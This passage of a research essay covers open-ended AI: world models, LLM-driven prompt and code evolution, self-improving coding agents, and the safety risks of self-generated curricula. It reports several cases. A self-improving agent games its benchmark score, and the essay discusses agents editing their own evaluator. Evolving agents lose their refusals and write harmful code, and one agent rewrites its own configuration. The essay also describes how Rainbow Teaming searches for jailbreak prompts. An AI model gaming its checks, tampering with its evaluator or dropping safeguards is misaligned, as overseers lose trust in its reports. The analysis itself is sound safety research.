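DeepMind doesn't pay the public price, and an agent that starts with Gemini's knowledge should need far less practice than one that starts from nothing. Even so, the calculation suggests that training at XLand's scale would be very expensive in Genie. A higher cost per minute makes it more important that the task setter chooses useful tasks.

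Smaller models need less computing power. Dreamer 4's world model runs in real time on a single graphics processor, whereas general models like Genie 3 often need many for one scene, according to Hafner and colleagues. But Dreamer 4's model can generate only Minecraft. A conventional game needs even less computing power and can run on an ordinary computer.

The public version of Genie 4 also has practical limits. 凤凰网 reports that even customers in the highest tier can run only ten sessions at once, which allows at most 240 hours of experience a day. The picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, even on a fast connection. Once a session ends, users can't return to it, so an agent can't retry a task from a saved point as SIMA 2 did in ordinary games. DeepMind may have other tools internally.

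### Situations nobody has filmed

The other limit is the range of situations that a model trained on recorded video can produce. Hafner and colleagues tested this in Minecraft, which has an ordinary landscape called the Overworld and two much stranger dimensions. One of these, the Nether, has lakes of lava and red blocks. A world model trained only on Overworld videos did badly when it had to continue a scene in the Nether.

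The model did much better when its training included videos of the other dimensions, even without a record of the players' actions there. On two measures of picture similarity, it achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought. So a model can apply controls learned in one place to another that its training covered only on video, but it can't predict what a place is like without any footage of it. This is encouraging for Genie, because the internet has far more video than recordings labelled with actions.

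*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue et al., 2025) found a similar limit in simple physics. The researchers trained video models on simulated objects that moved and collided according to exact laws. The models predicted new examples almost perfectly when these resembled the training data, and they got better at new combinations of familiar elements as training scaled up. But they failed when conditions such as speed fell outside the training range, because they copied the most similar training example and hadn't learned the general law.

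New combinations can still be very useful. Genie learned from a vast range of videos, so Waymo can use it to simulate events that its own cars have never recorded, such as encountering an elephant on the road. It is much less certain that the elephant would behave realistically when a car approached, since few people have filmed that.

Hughes and colleagues' argument about fixed datasets also applies to Genie. A capable enough agent practising there would eventually learn everything it could from the generator. People and Gemini can postpone that point by writing prompts that combine things in new ways. But the "unlimited curriculum" that Parker-Holder and Fruchter promise is unlimited in Hughes and colleagues' sense only if the generator keeps learning from new data.

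Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a way to supply that data. The agent practises in the learned world, then acts in the real one and records what happens, and the world model trains on the new recordings before the next round. They suggested rewarding the agent for going where the model predicts badly, so that it collects the recordings the model needs most. DoNews recommends something similar for driverless cars, where each failure on the road would be used for new training and tests. For a robot, collecting data this way would bring back some of the expense and danger of practising in the real world, which Genie was supposed to avoid.

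## Can language models drive open-ended search over prompts and programs?

Prompts and programs avoid several of the problems with generated worlds. They are very easy to copy, a program does exactly what its code specifies, and a computer can often test the result automatically. The second branch of the agenda therefore searches over text and code, using a language model to modify them.

Most of these systems run the same loop:

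1. Keep an archive of candidates, such as prompts or programs.
2. Choose one or more of them and ask a language model for a variation.
3. Score the new candidate.
4. Keep it if it is good, or if it differs enough from the others.

Earlier evolutionary algorithms, such as those Lehman and Stanley used in their robot maze experiments, relied on random mutations. A random change to a sentence or program nearly always ruins it, but a language model can make meaningful changes. The model can also help select candidates, as Hughes and colleagues suggested. Rainbow Teaming uses language models for both mutation and selection to search for prompts that make other models produce undesirable output.

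### Promptbreeder

In 2023, the wording of a prompt could greatly affect how well a language model reasoned, and people mostly found good wordings by trial and error. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) automated this search at Google DeepMind. Rocktäschel was one of the five authors.

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each has two task-prompts, which the model receives one after the other as it works on a question, and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. For school mathematics problems, the search runs as follows:

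1. To create a task-prompt, the program joins a random mutation-prompt ("Make a variant of the prompt"), a random thinking style ("Let's think step by step") and a one-sentence description of the problem. The language model's continuation becomes the task-prompt.
2. The program pairs the units at random and tests each on 100 questions from the training set.
3. In each pair, a mutated copy of the better unit replaces the worse one.
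4. The program repeats the contest, typically for 20 to 30 generations.

The usual mutation applies the unit's mutation-prompt M to its task-prompt P. Promptbreeder can also rewrite M itself, using a further instruction H:

new P = LLM(M + P)

new M = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, and H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately uses the new mutation-prompt to rewrite the unit's task-prompt, so a mutation-prompt survives only if it produces task-prompts that lead to good answers.

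The program picks at random among nine kinds of mutation. One gives the model a correct solution and asks what instruction might have led to it. Another lists the population's prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. When told the true order, the model tended to produce a prompt too similar to the last one on the list.

The table compares Promptbreeder with the human-designed prompt Plan-and-Solve+ and the earlier automatic method APE. All three used Google's PaLM 2 model without worked examples.

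| Correct answers | Plan-and-Solve+ | APE | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.5% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 39.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 50.1% | 38.4% | 71.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.3% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

These figures are out of date, since current models can prove major theorems, but how Promptbreeder got them is still interesting. Its best GSM8K prompt without worked examples was essentially the word "SOLUTION", which few people would have thought to try. The prompt is novel, but a human observer learns little from it about what the next good prompt will look like.

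Removing any self-referential step hurt performance in nearly all cases. But rewriting the problem description at the start helped most, so the results don't show that the gains came mainly from evolving the mutation-prompts. H and the order in which the model received its prompts also stayed the same throughout. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed order leaves the system far less open-ended than human thought.

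### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

Promptbreeder's questions came from existing benchmarks. *OMNI* (2023), which Jenny Zhang wrote with Lehman, Stanley and Clune, instead uses a language model to help choose what an agent should learn next. A curriculum based only on learning progress can waste time on endless trivial variations, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. These may all be learnable, but a person would soon lose interest in them. OMNI therefore uses the language model to identify which learnable tasks are also interesting.

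OMNI could choose only from a narrow range of tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed much of this restriction by having a language model write the environments as Python code. The system works like this:

1. It picks a task from its archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn. A language model uses these to propose a new task in words.
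2. A language model writes code for the world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
3. A language model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
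5. A separate piece of generated code checks whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, the system can make the task easier or change the reward. After a limited number of attempts, it files the task as a failure.

The agent was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move forwards and backwards, turn and jump. In one run, it learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system's later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

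Faldor and colleagues skipped agent training in their longest demonstration because it is slow. The system generated 200 tasks, and they assumed that an agent would solve each one. It started from three descriptions without any moving objects and went on to generate tasks with moving platforms, levers and deliveries between rooms. In a shorter run that they show as an example, which included training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six.

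Versions without the archive, or without the judgement of interestingness, produced significantly less variety. They also produced fewer tasks that were suitably difficult, eventually solved by the system, and considered interesting by a language model. The full system's count of such tasks kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to continue. This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as SIMA 2's scores, because a language model both steered the search and helped to measure its success. The check for task completion was also imperfect. In a study with 50 people, it agreed with human judgement only 72.7 per cent of the time.

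The system's scenery is less realistic than Genie's, but unlike Genie it keeps an exact record of where every object is. Faldor and colleagues accept that the system is not yet Darwin Complete, because the language model wrote code for only one physics simulator, PyBullet. They also trained a separate specialist for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that the curriculum would make a single agent more general.

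### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's best-known successes in using language models to search over programs are on problems that people choose and a computer can score. FunSearch evolves programs that represent new mathematical results. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, starts with a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to the fitness function in natural selection. Language models propose changes to the better programs, and the system keeps some variety in its database, for example by evolving separate groups, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate certain optimisation problems. Its answers can surprise its users, but it doesn't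 choose the next problem, and people still do much of the work of deciding what to look for. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the goals so that the search would produce valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves a program for its user, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, with Clune as a senior author, built it at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

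It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and gives it two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from its archive.
2. A language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
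4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The probability that the system chooses an agent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it has. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two have almost the same chance of being selected. Weaker agents therefore remain available as stepping stones.

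The main experiments ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent, about the same as the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked. The system had learned to edit parts of files, make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

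Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions:

| Best agent's score | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system improved by only three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. One bad change could spoil everything that followed, because the system couldn't return to an earlier agent. A version that always returned to the best agent recovered well over half of the loss. The remaining gap, about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, is better evidence for stepping stones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only the best agent would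 have abandoned them.

The last row isolates the effect of self-improvement. Even when the original agent wrote every change, the system made more than half of its gains, so much of the progress came from ordinary search with a capable language model. Letting better agents make the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

The headline scores probably also overstate the gains somewhat, because the system selected agents using many of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2. The improvements also transfer less clearly to other language models than Zhang and colleagues suggest. When moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 for the starting agent with the same model. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little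 more than one percentage point with either Claude model.

### Agents that edit the way they improve

Researchers soon produced many variations. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds experience sharing between agents.

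The most direct successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta, where Jenny Zhang and two co-authors were interns. It identifies a weakness in the original design, which is that self-improvement depends on the agent's task being similar to modifying itself. An agent that gets better at programming can write better changes to its own code, but getting better at poetry doesn't help it do that. People also wrote the step that suggests improvements, and the original system couldn't alter it.

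A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that makes changes, and it can edit both parts. Its starting instruction is little more than "Modify any part of the codebase". In the same run, the researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On the robot task, a standard reward function scores 0.348.

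| Median score on unseen tests | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. A coin toss would get about half of them right, so some of the early progress came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did not beat the hand-adapted version by a statistically significant margin, but it matched that version without anyone adapting it, and the archive was again essential.

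The researchers then tested whether the system had learned how to improve. They took the part that makes changes from the finished hyperagents, froze it, and used it to build a grader for mathematical olympiad solutions, a task it had never encountered. After 50 rounds, the median grader scored 0.620, compared with 0 when the original version of that part made the changes. During its earlier runs, the system had written a tracker for past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked, which would be useful for almost any task.

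This is stronger evidence of learning to improve than the 2025 paper offered. However, the advantage shrank when the system edited itself for 200 rounds. Starting from the experienced hyperagents gave 0.640, compared with 0.610 from scratch, and the difference was not significant. The earlier experience gave the search a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it raised the level the search could reach.

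### What stays fixed

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and write that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Each of the systems still has important parts that the search can't change:

| System | What the search changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and mutation-prompts | Questions, scoring, language model |
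| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, worlds, rewards and agents | Language models that propose and judge tasks, simulator, robot |
| AlphaEvolve | A program | Problem and evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark, language models, step that suggests changes, choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including how it makes changes | Tasks, evaluator, language model, choice of parents |

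A system with a fixed scorer can still qualify as open-ended under the 2024 definition, as AlphaGo does although the rules of Go never change. But AlphaGo's opponent improved along with it, whereas a benchmark stays equally hard. Once an agent has solved every task, the score can't distinguish it from a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine stops choosing agents as parents once they reach a perfect score. The search could keep producing different code after that, but it would drift, much like the random walk that passes the formal test.

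It is less clear that a frozen language model limits the search. An archive gives the model ideas to recombine, and a benchmark separates the good combinations from the bad. Hughes and colleagues allowed for this exception when they discussed models trained on fixed data. The experiments show that a frozen model can build on its own discoveries for about a hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues expected the frozen model to limit the Darwin Gödel Machine eventually, and proposed letting future versions retrain it.

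The systems probably do better on learnability than on lasting novelty. Hughes and colleagues regard POET's courses as learnable because each differs only slightly from its parent, and agents that change one feature at a time should be learnable for the same reason. But none of these experiments tested whether an observer could predict later artifacts from earlier ones. At most, the systems may be finitely open-ended over the length of the runs, and even that is inferred from rising scores and growing variety.

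OMNI-EPIC comes closest to the definition's intent because it invents new problems, though its agents don't improve the system that invents them. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents improve themselves but don't invent new problems. The papers on these two systems suggest combining the approaches so that the tasks change as the agent improves. Hyperagents can't yet do this, although in preliminary experiments they have begun to modify how the system chooses parents.

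Zhang and colleagues prevented the hyperagents from changing the evaluator, partly for safety. An agent that could edit its own evaluator might raise its score by making the evaluation easier.

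## What safety problems do self-generated curricula raise?

Keeping the evaluator out of a system's reach, as the designers of hyperagents did, solves only part of the safety problem. When a system also decides what to practise, its developers know less about which abilities it will acquire, and the results of last month's safety test may no longer apply.

Hughes and colleagues discuss such risks near the end of the 2024 paper. They look at how knowledge passes between people and AI systems, and divide the risks into five areas:

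- What the AI creates and does. New knowledge can have harmful uses as well as good ones, and the danger grows if the system acts on it immediately. An agent may also game its specification or pursue the wrong goal in new situations.
- Whether people understand it. Overseers need to grasp at least roughly why a new artifact matters, and this gets harder as the artifacts become more complex.
- Whether people can guide it. An open-ended system often has no clear objective for its designers to correct. It may also disappear into obscure theorems or useless proteins.
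- How society adapts. Governments that act early know too little about an invention, while those that wait may find a harmful one already entrenched.
- Risks of the whole. Every part may be safe and the combination unsafe. Two systems that are open-ended on their own could even interact in a way that stops both from discovering anything new.

Hughes and colleagues say that solutions to these problems are minimum specifications for a system worth building. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. But their discussion is brief, and they don't explain how a particular curriculum would lead to a particular failure.

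### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines why open-ended AI systems are hard to guide. It distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents try to get. Its main example is biological evolution, which it treats as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence.

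| Level | Meaning | In the evolution example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the algorithm rewards | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | What the agents pursue | Food, sex and other things that helped their ancestors reproduce |

In ordinary machine learning, the reward closely matches the aim. A developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good, so the designer, like an economic regulator, sets conditions without directly choosing the results. Rewarding the aim directly would bring back the problem of the deceptive maze, where a search rewarded for getting closer to the goal gets stuck in dead ends.

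A drive can also diverge from its original purpose when the environment changes. Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a failure. People use birth control, and they care about justice and creativity for reasons that have little to do with having more descendants. They think nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity having outgrown evolution's incentives. Much AI safety research instead aims to bind an agent firmly to a well-chosen objective, because a powerful system pursuing even a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage.

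The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who approve of how evolution turned out are products of it. An AI that outgrew the incentives people had given it might also approve of the outcome, even if that outcome was bad for people.

The evidence on whether anyone can steer such a process is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Cane toads released in Australia did severe ecological damage and didn't reduce the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that breeders select again in every generation, whereas releasing the toads was a single intervention in a complicated system. This suggests that repeated checks give more control than careful initial settings, though two cases can't establish it.

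Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed measuring how predictable an open-ended system is by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random choices. If the copies soon produced very different things, the designers would have little hope of predicting the result from the starting conditions. The paper makes few confident recommendations and leaves open whether anyone can resolve the tension between creativity and control.

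### Why a safety certificate expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that one-time testing can't show that an open-ended system is safe. The paper uses Hughes and colleagues' (2024) definition of open-endedness and covers much of the same material, but adds some risks. One is poor traceability: a small early change can affect everything that follows, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a harmful behaviour or find its cause. Another is that people's values may gradually adapt to what the system produces, when the system should be adapting to people's values.

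The central argument concerns time. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from the artifact at time T, and let ε be the most harm anyone is willing to accept. A safety certificate issued at time t fails if, for some t < T < T′:

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε

In words, one future artifact is acceptably safe and a later one is not.

The formula doesn't quite capture the worry. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so it describes a danger that the observer can already see coming. The harder case is an artifact that looks safe at time t and dangerous only once the observer has learned more:

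R(t, T′) ≤ ε but R(t′, T′) > ε for some later t′

Novelty alone doesn't imply either kind of failure, because an artifact can be hard to predict but harmless. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that alignment requires a notion of human values that the definition of open-endedness doesn't contain.

The novelty condition counts against one-time certification, but the learnability condition supports continuous monitoring, because an overseer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. Sheth and colleagues broadly propose this approach. They want monitoring, safety training and tests to change along with the system, and they suggest limiting the increase in complexity from one artifact to the next. They also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

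This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. If no certificate lasts, developers can't finish the safety work before deployment and can only have the means of checking ready. The paper is also ambiguous about how much development should wait. It calls for addressing the risks before further development in its statement of position, but denies in its reply to critics that development should be broadly constrained.

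Another claim is that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. The evidence comes from OpenClaw, a system for running personal AI agents. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, and its public registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Popular software released in a hurry often has such problems, so the case doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A more efficient safety test, for example, could make a system safer without reducing its speed or novelty.

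### Five ways for a curriculum to fail

A self-generated curriculum can go wrong in at least five ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Failure | Observed or argued? |
|---|---|
| The agent games its score | Observed in a self-improving system |
| The curriculum teaches abilities nobody planned | Unplanned abilities observed, resulting harm argued |
| The agent's goal matches the training worlds by accident | Argued |
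| Safety tests go out of date | Observed in language models |
| Task setter, agent and judge share the same errors | Argued |

### Gaming a learned reward

Suppose a household robot practises tidying rooms, and a reward model scores videos of its attempts, much as Gemini scored SIMA 2's. In 1 per cent of attempts, the robot pushes the clutter behind the sofa. The videos of these attempts show a clean floor, so the reward model gives them twice the average score of the others. If each new generation repeats behaviours in proportion to their scores, the odds of hiding the clutter double every time. With these invented figures, the robot hides the clutter in 56 per cent of attempts after seven generations and 91 per cent after ten. A person who checked 100 attempts at the start would have seen it about once.

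Unlike a fixed list of tasks, a self-generated curriculum makes this worse. The task setter concentrates on skills with low scores, so it stops setting tidying tasks once the scores are high, and the false success goes unnoticed just as it becomes a habit. The task setter may then move on to harder tasks that depend on the robot being able to tidy.

Zhang and colleagues found that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. However, they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents.

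Something similar can happen without any training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a memory of past cases, each with the action taken and the feedback it received. In one example, a customer-service agent had learned that refunds lead to good ratings, so it offered them to customers who hadn't asked. The researchers wrote 40 test cases about sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of them, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had been rated well before, against the interests of the user or the business. This shows that an agent can pick up a bad shortcut from accurate records of its own success, but the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

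### Abilities nobody asked for

A task setter that selects tasks for learnability can do so without checking whether anyone wants the resulting skill. For example, an office agent's curriculum might start with opening documents, move on to finding files in the wrong folder, and then to getting at files the agent has no permission to read. Each task is slightly harder than the one before, and the last may offer the most learning progress. Asking a language model which tasks are interesting, as OMNI does, may not help, because getting past an obstacle is more interesting than opening another document.

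*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents which modify themselves may acquire abilities beyond their original design. It cites robots that taught themselves to handle objects in ways their training data didn't cover, which was what their developers wanted. That unplanned abilities could become dangerous has been argued but not demonstrated, although it would require only a task setter that can't tell dangerous abilities from other unplanned ones.

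Filtering out bad results may also come too late. Systems such as POET create a candidate, test it, and then decide whether to keep it. If the candidate controls a real robot, the test itself can cause damage. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask whether a search can find what its designers want without ever trying anything catastrophic. They suggest a simple benchmark in which novelty search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without testing any that crash into a wall. This is difficult because such a search normally identifies bad behaviours by testing them.

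### A goal that fits by accident

A self-generated curriculum can teach the wrong goal even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot practises finding a named shop in generated streets, and the generator happens to give that shop the brightest sign in nearly every street. In those streets, a robot that looks for the right shop and a robot that looks for the brightest sign behave identically and get the same high score, so training on them can't distinguish the two. In a real street where another shop has the brightest sign, the second robot will still navigate well, but it will go to the wrong shop.

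It isn't obvious whether a self-generated curriculum makes this more likely. A system that creates millions of varied streets may break accidental links that a short list of human-designed streets would contain, but only if the streets vary in the feature that matters. A task setter that looks for low scores won't detect the problem, because the scores are high in every street the generator makes. Selecting tasks by regret won't detect it either, unless the system happens to create a street where the right shop has a dull sign. Hughes and colleagues cite research on goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning but give no case from an open-ended system.

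### Tests that go out of date

There is better evidence that safety tests can stop being valid. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, in which one language model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout training, even though the curriculum consisted of programming problems.

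SEAgent learns to operate a computer by generating harder and harder tasks suited to its current ability. In tests before this training, the agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer recognised the websites as a risk.

In a third experiment, a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems and kept them in its memory, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it collected the strategies, and 54.4 per cent with them in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

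*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found the same decline over up to 800 steps, even when all the experience was harmless. It attributes the decline mainly to experience of carrying out tasks. That makes sense, since records of completed tasks contain few refusals.

The main limitation of these results is that comparing a model before and after training can't show that the self-generated tasks caused the change. Tasks chosen by people might have had the same effect, as SIMA 2's lower science scores after training on gameplay suggest. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started from base models, which typically have had little safety training to lose. The results are still a reason to repeat safety tests after any further training. Repeated testing is a bigger burden for a self-generated curriculum, because the training is meant never to stop.

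The interval between safety tests matters too. Sheth and colleagues describe a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later, so a monthly test could have missed it.

### One model in three roles

SIMA 2's task setter, agent and judge are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a robot has to put medicine out of a child's reach, and all three models underestimate how high a child can climb. The agent chooses a shelf that is too low, the judge scores this as a success, and the task setter treats the skill as mastered.

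The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that the agent gets 10 per cent of attempts wrong, that each judge overlooks 10 per cent of errors if its mistakes are independent, and that an attempt earns a reward only if every judge approves.

| Attempts that are wrong but rewarded (invented figures) | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' mistakes are independent of the agent's | 1% | 0.1% |
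| Judges share all the agent's mistakes | 10% | 10% |

If the models share all their errors, a second judge catches none that the first one misses. Training then reinforces those errors, and agreement between the models makes the result look more reliable than it is. Real models would fall between the two rows. Absolute-Zero shows that one model can both set and solve tasks. Shao and colleagues measured its safety but did not test whether it made the same errors in both roles.

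### Does safety coincide with usefulness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that the work needed to keep an open-ended system useful also makes it safer. If a system's artifacts become too complex for people to understand, nobody can oversee it properly, so it may be unsafe. But people also can no longer learn from the artifacts, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. Developers who want a useful open-ended system therefore have to keep it understandable.

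People can often make use of a system they can't learn from, whereas the argument also needs the premise that they get little use out of one. They can test or measure the system's results without understanding them. An airline can measure how much fuel a new timetable saves without knowing why the timetable works. Promptbreeder's best prompt for school mathematics raised scores but taught people almost nothing about good prompts. A computer check showed that the first version of the Riemann proof was correct before anyone could have read it all.

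Hughes and colleagues could answer that this works only for a while. Someone who doesn't understand the results can't choose a good direction for the search, and the system may end up producing obscure theorems. That gives a developer a reason to understand some of the results, but perhaps only those that affect the next product. A developer who predicts only profits may find the system learnable without ever examining its side effects.

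Learnability makes oversight easier, but it also makes harmful discoveries easier to use, so a system that people understand can still be unsafe. A clear recipe for a poison, for example, is more dangerous than an obscure one because more people can follow it.

Theoretical computer science provides some evidence on whether useful results and understanding go together. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The programme committee fears that people who write such papers couldn't answer basic questions about their own talks.

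The new rules are meant to make authors understand their work. Each paper needs a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's instructions explicitly allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever its technical merits. Nobody may submit more than five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

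The conference needs these rules because useful results don't always bring understanding. The committee's concern extends to papers that solve important problems, which are the kind of results Hughes and colleagues hope for. But even if an author doesn't understand a proof, another expert might study it and learn a great deal, so the system that produced it could still be open-ended for the field as a whole. The committee also doesn't estimate how many such papers there are, and the number can't be inferred from the rise in submissions.

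The rules show what it takes to make understanding a condition of success. STOC can insist on it because one of its main purposes is for researchers to explain their work to one another. A company that sells a faster algorithm has much less reason to reject one that its engineers can't explain, unless its customers or a regulator demand an explanation. Because the rules are evidence about research and not business, they don't show that any company has profited from a discovery nobody understands.

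## Which safeguards exist, and can open-ended search serve safety?

Open-ended search can also look for an AI system's failures by continually generating new and varied tests. It may find problems that human testers miss, since they tend to check for the ones they expect. Developers can then train the system on the failures it finds. Researchers have tried this with prompts for language models and mazes for simple agents.

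### An archive of failures

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues automated it for language models by searching for prompts that lead a model to give an answer it should have refused. Their method sorts prompts into a grid, where one side might list kinds of harm and the other styles of request, and keeps the best prompt found so far for each combination. Without the grid, a search for the most effective prompts might return hundreds of versions of one trick.

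The method needs three components, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists as the features that define the grid, a way of changing prompts, and a model that judges which prompt works better. They fit together like this:

1. The program draws a prompt from the archive and chooses a cell for the new one.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
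4. The judging model compares the result with that of the cell's current prompt, and the more effective prompt keeps the place.

Old prompts serve as stepping stones, because a prompt that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. The target model can then be trained on the finished archive, with a safe answer paired with each prompt. Variety matters because a model trained against a single weakness may keep all its others.

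Testing the retrained model on the same prompts would show little, because it may only have learned to recognise them. A better check is to run a new search against it and see how many cells of the archive fill up again. If developers kept alternating between search and retraining, the model and the archive would each improve in response to the other, much as AlphaGo improved by playing itself.

However, people choose the grid's categories in advance, and the search can't change them. The search can find a surprising prompt for a listed kind of harm, but the grid has no cell for a kind that nobody listed. POET could likewise invent new obstacle courses but no new type of obstacle. The grid's size also limits how many prompts the archive holds, though a single run can produce hundreds.

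Samvelyan and colleagues point out that the search is less attractive to people who want to misuse a model, because it needs a lot of computation and is less likely than a directed attack to produce a prompt for one particular purpose. This is a fair point about a single malicious user, but developers still have to protect the archive, because it is a collection of working attacks until they have repaired the model.

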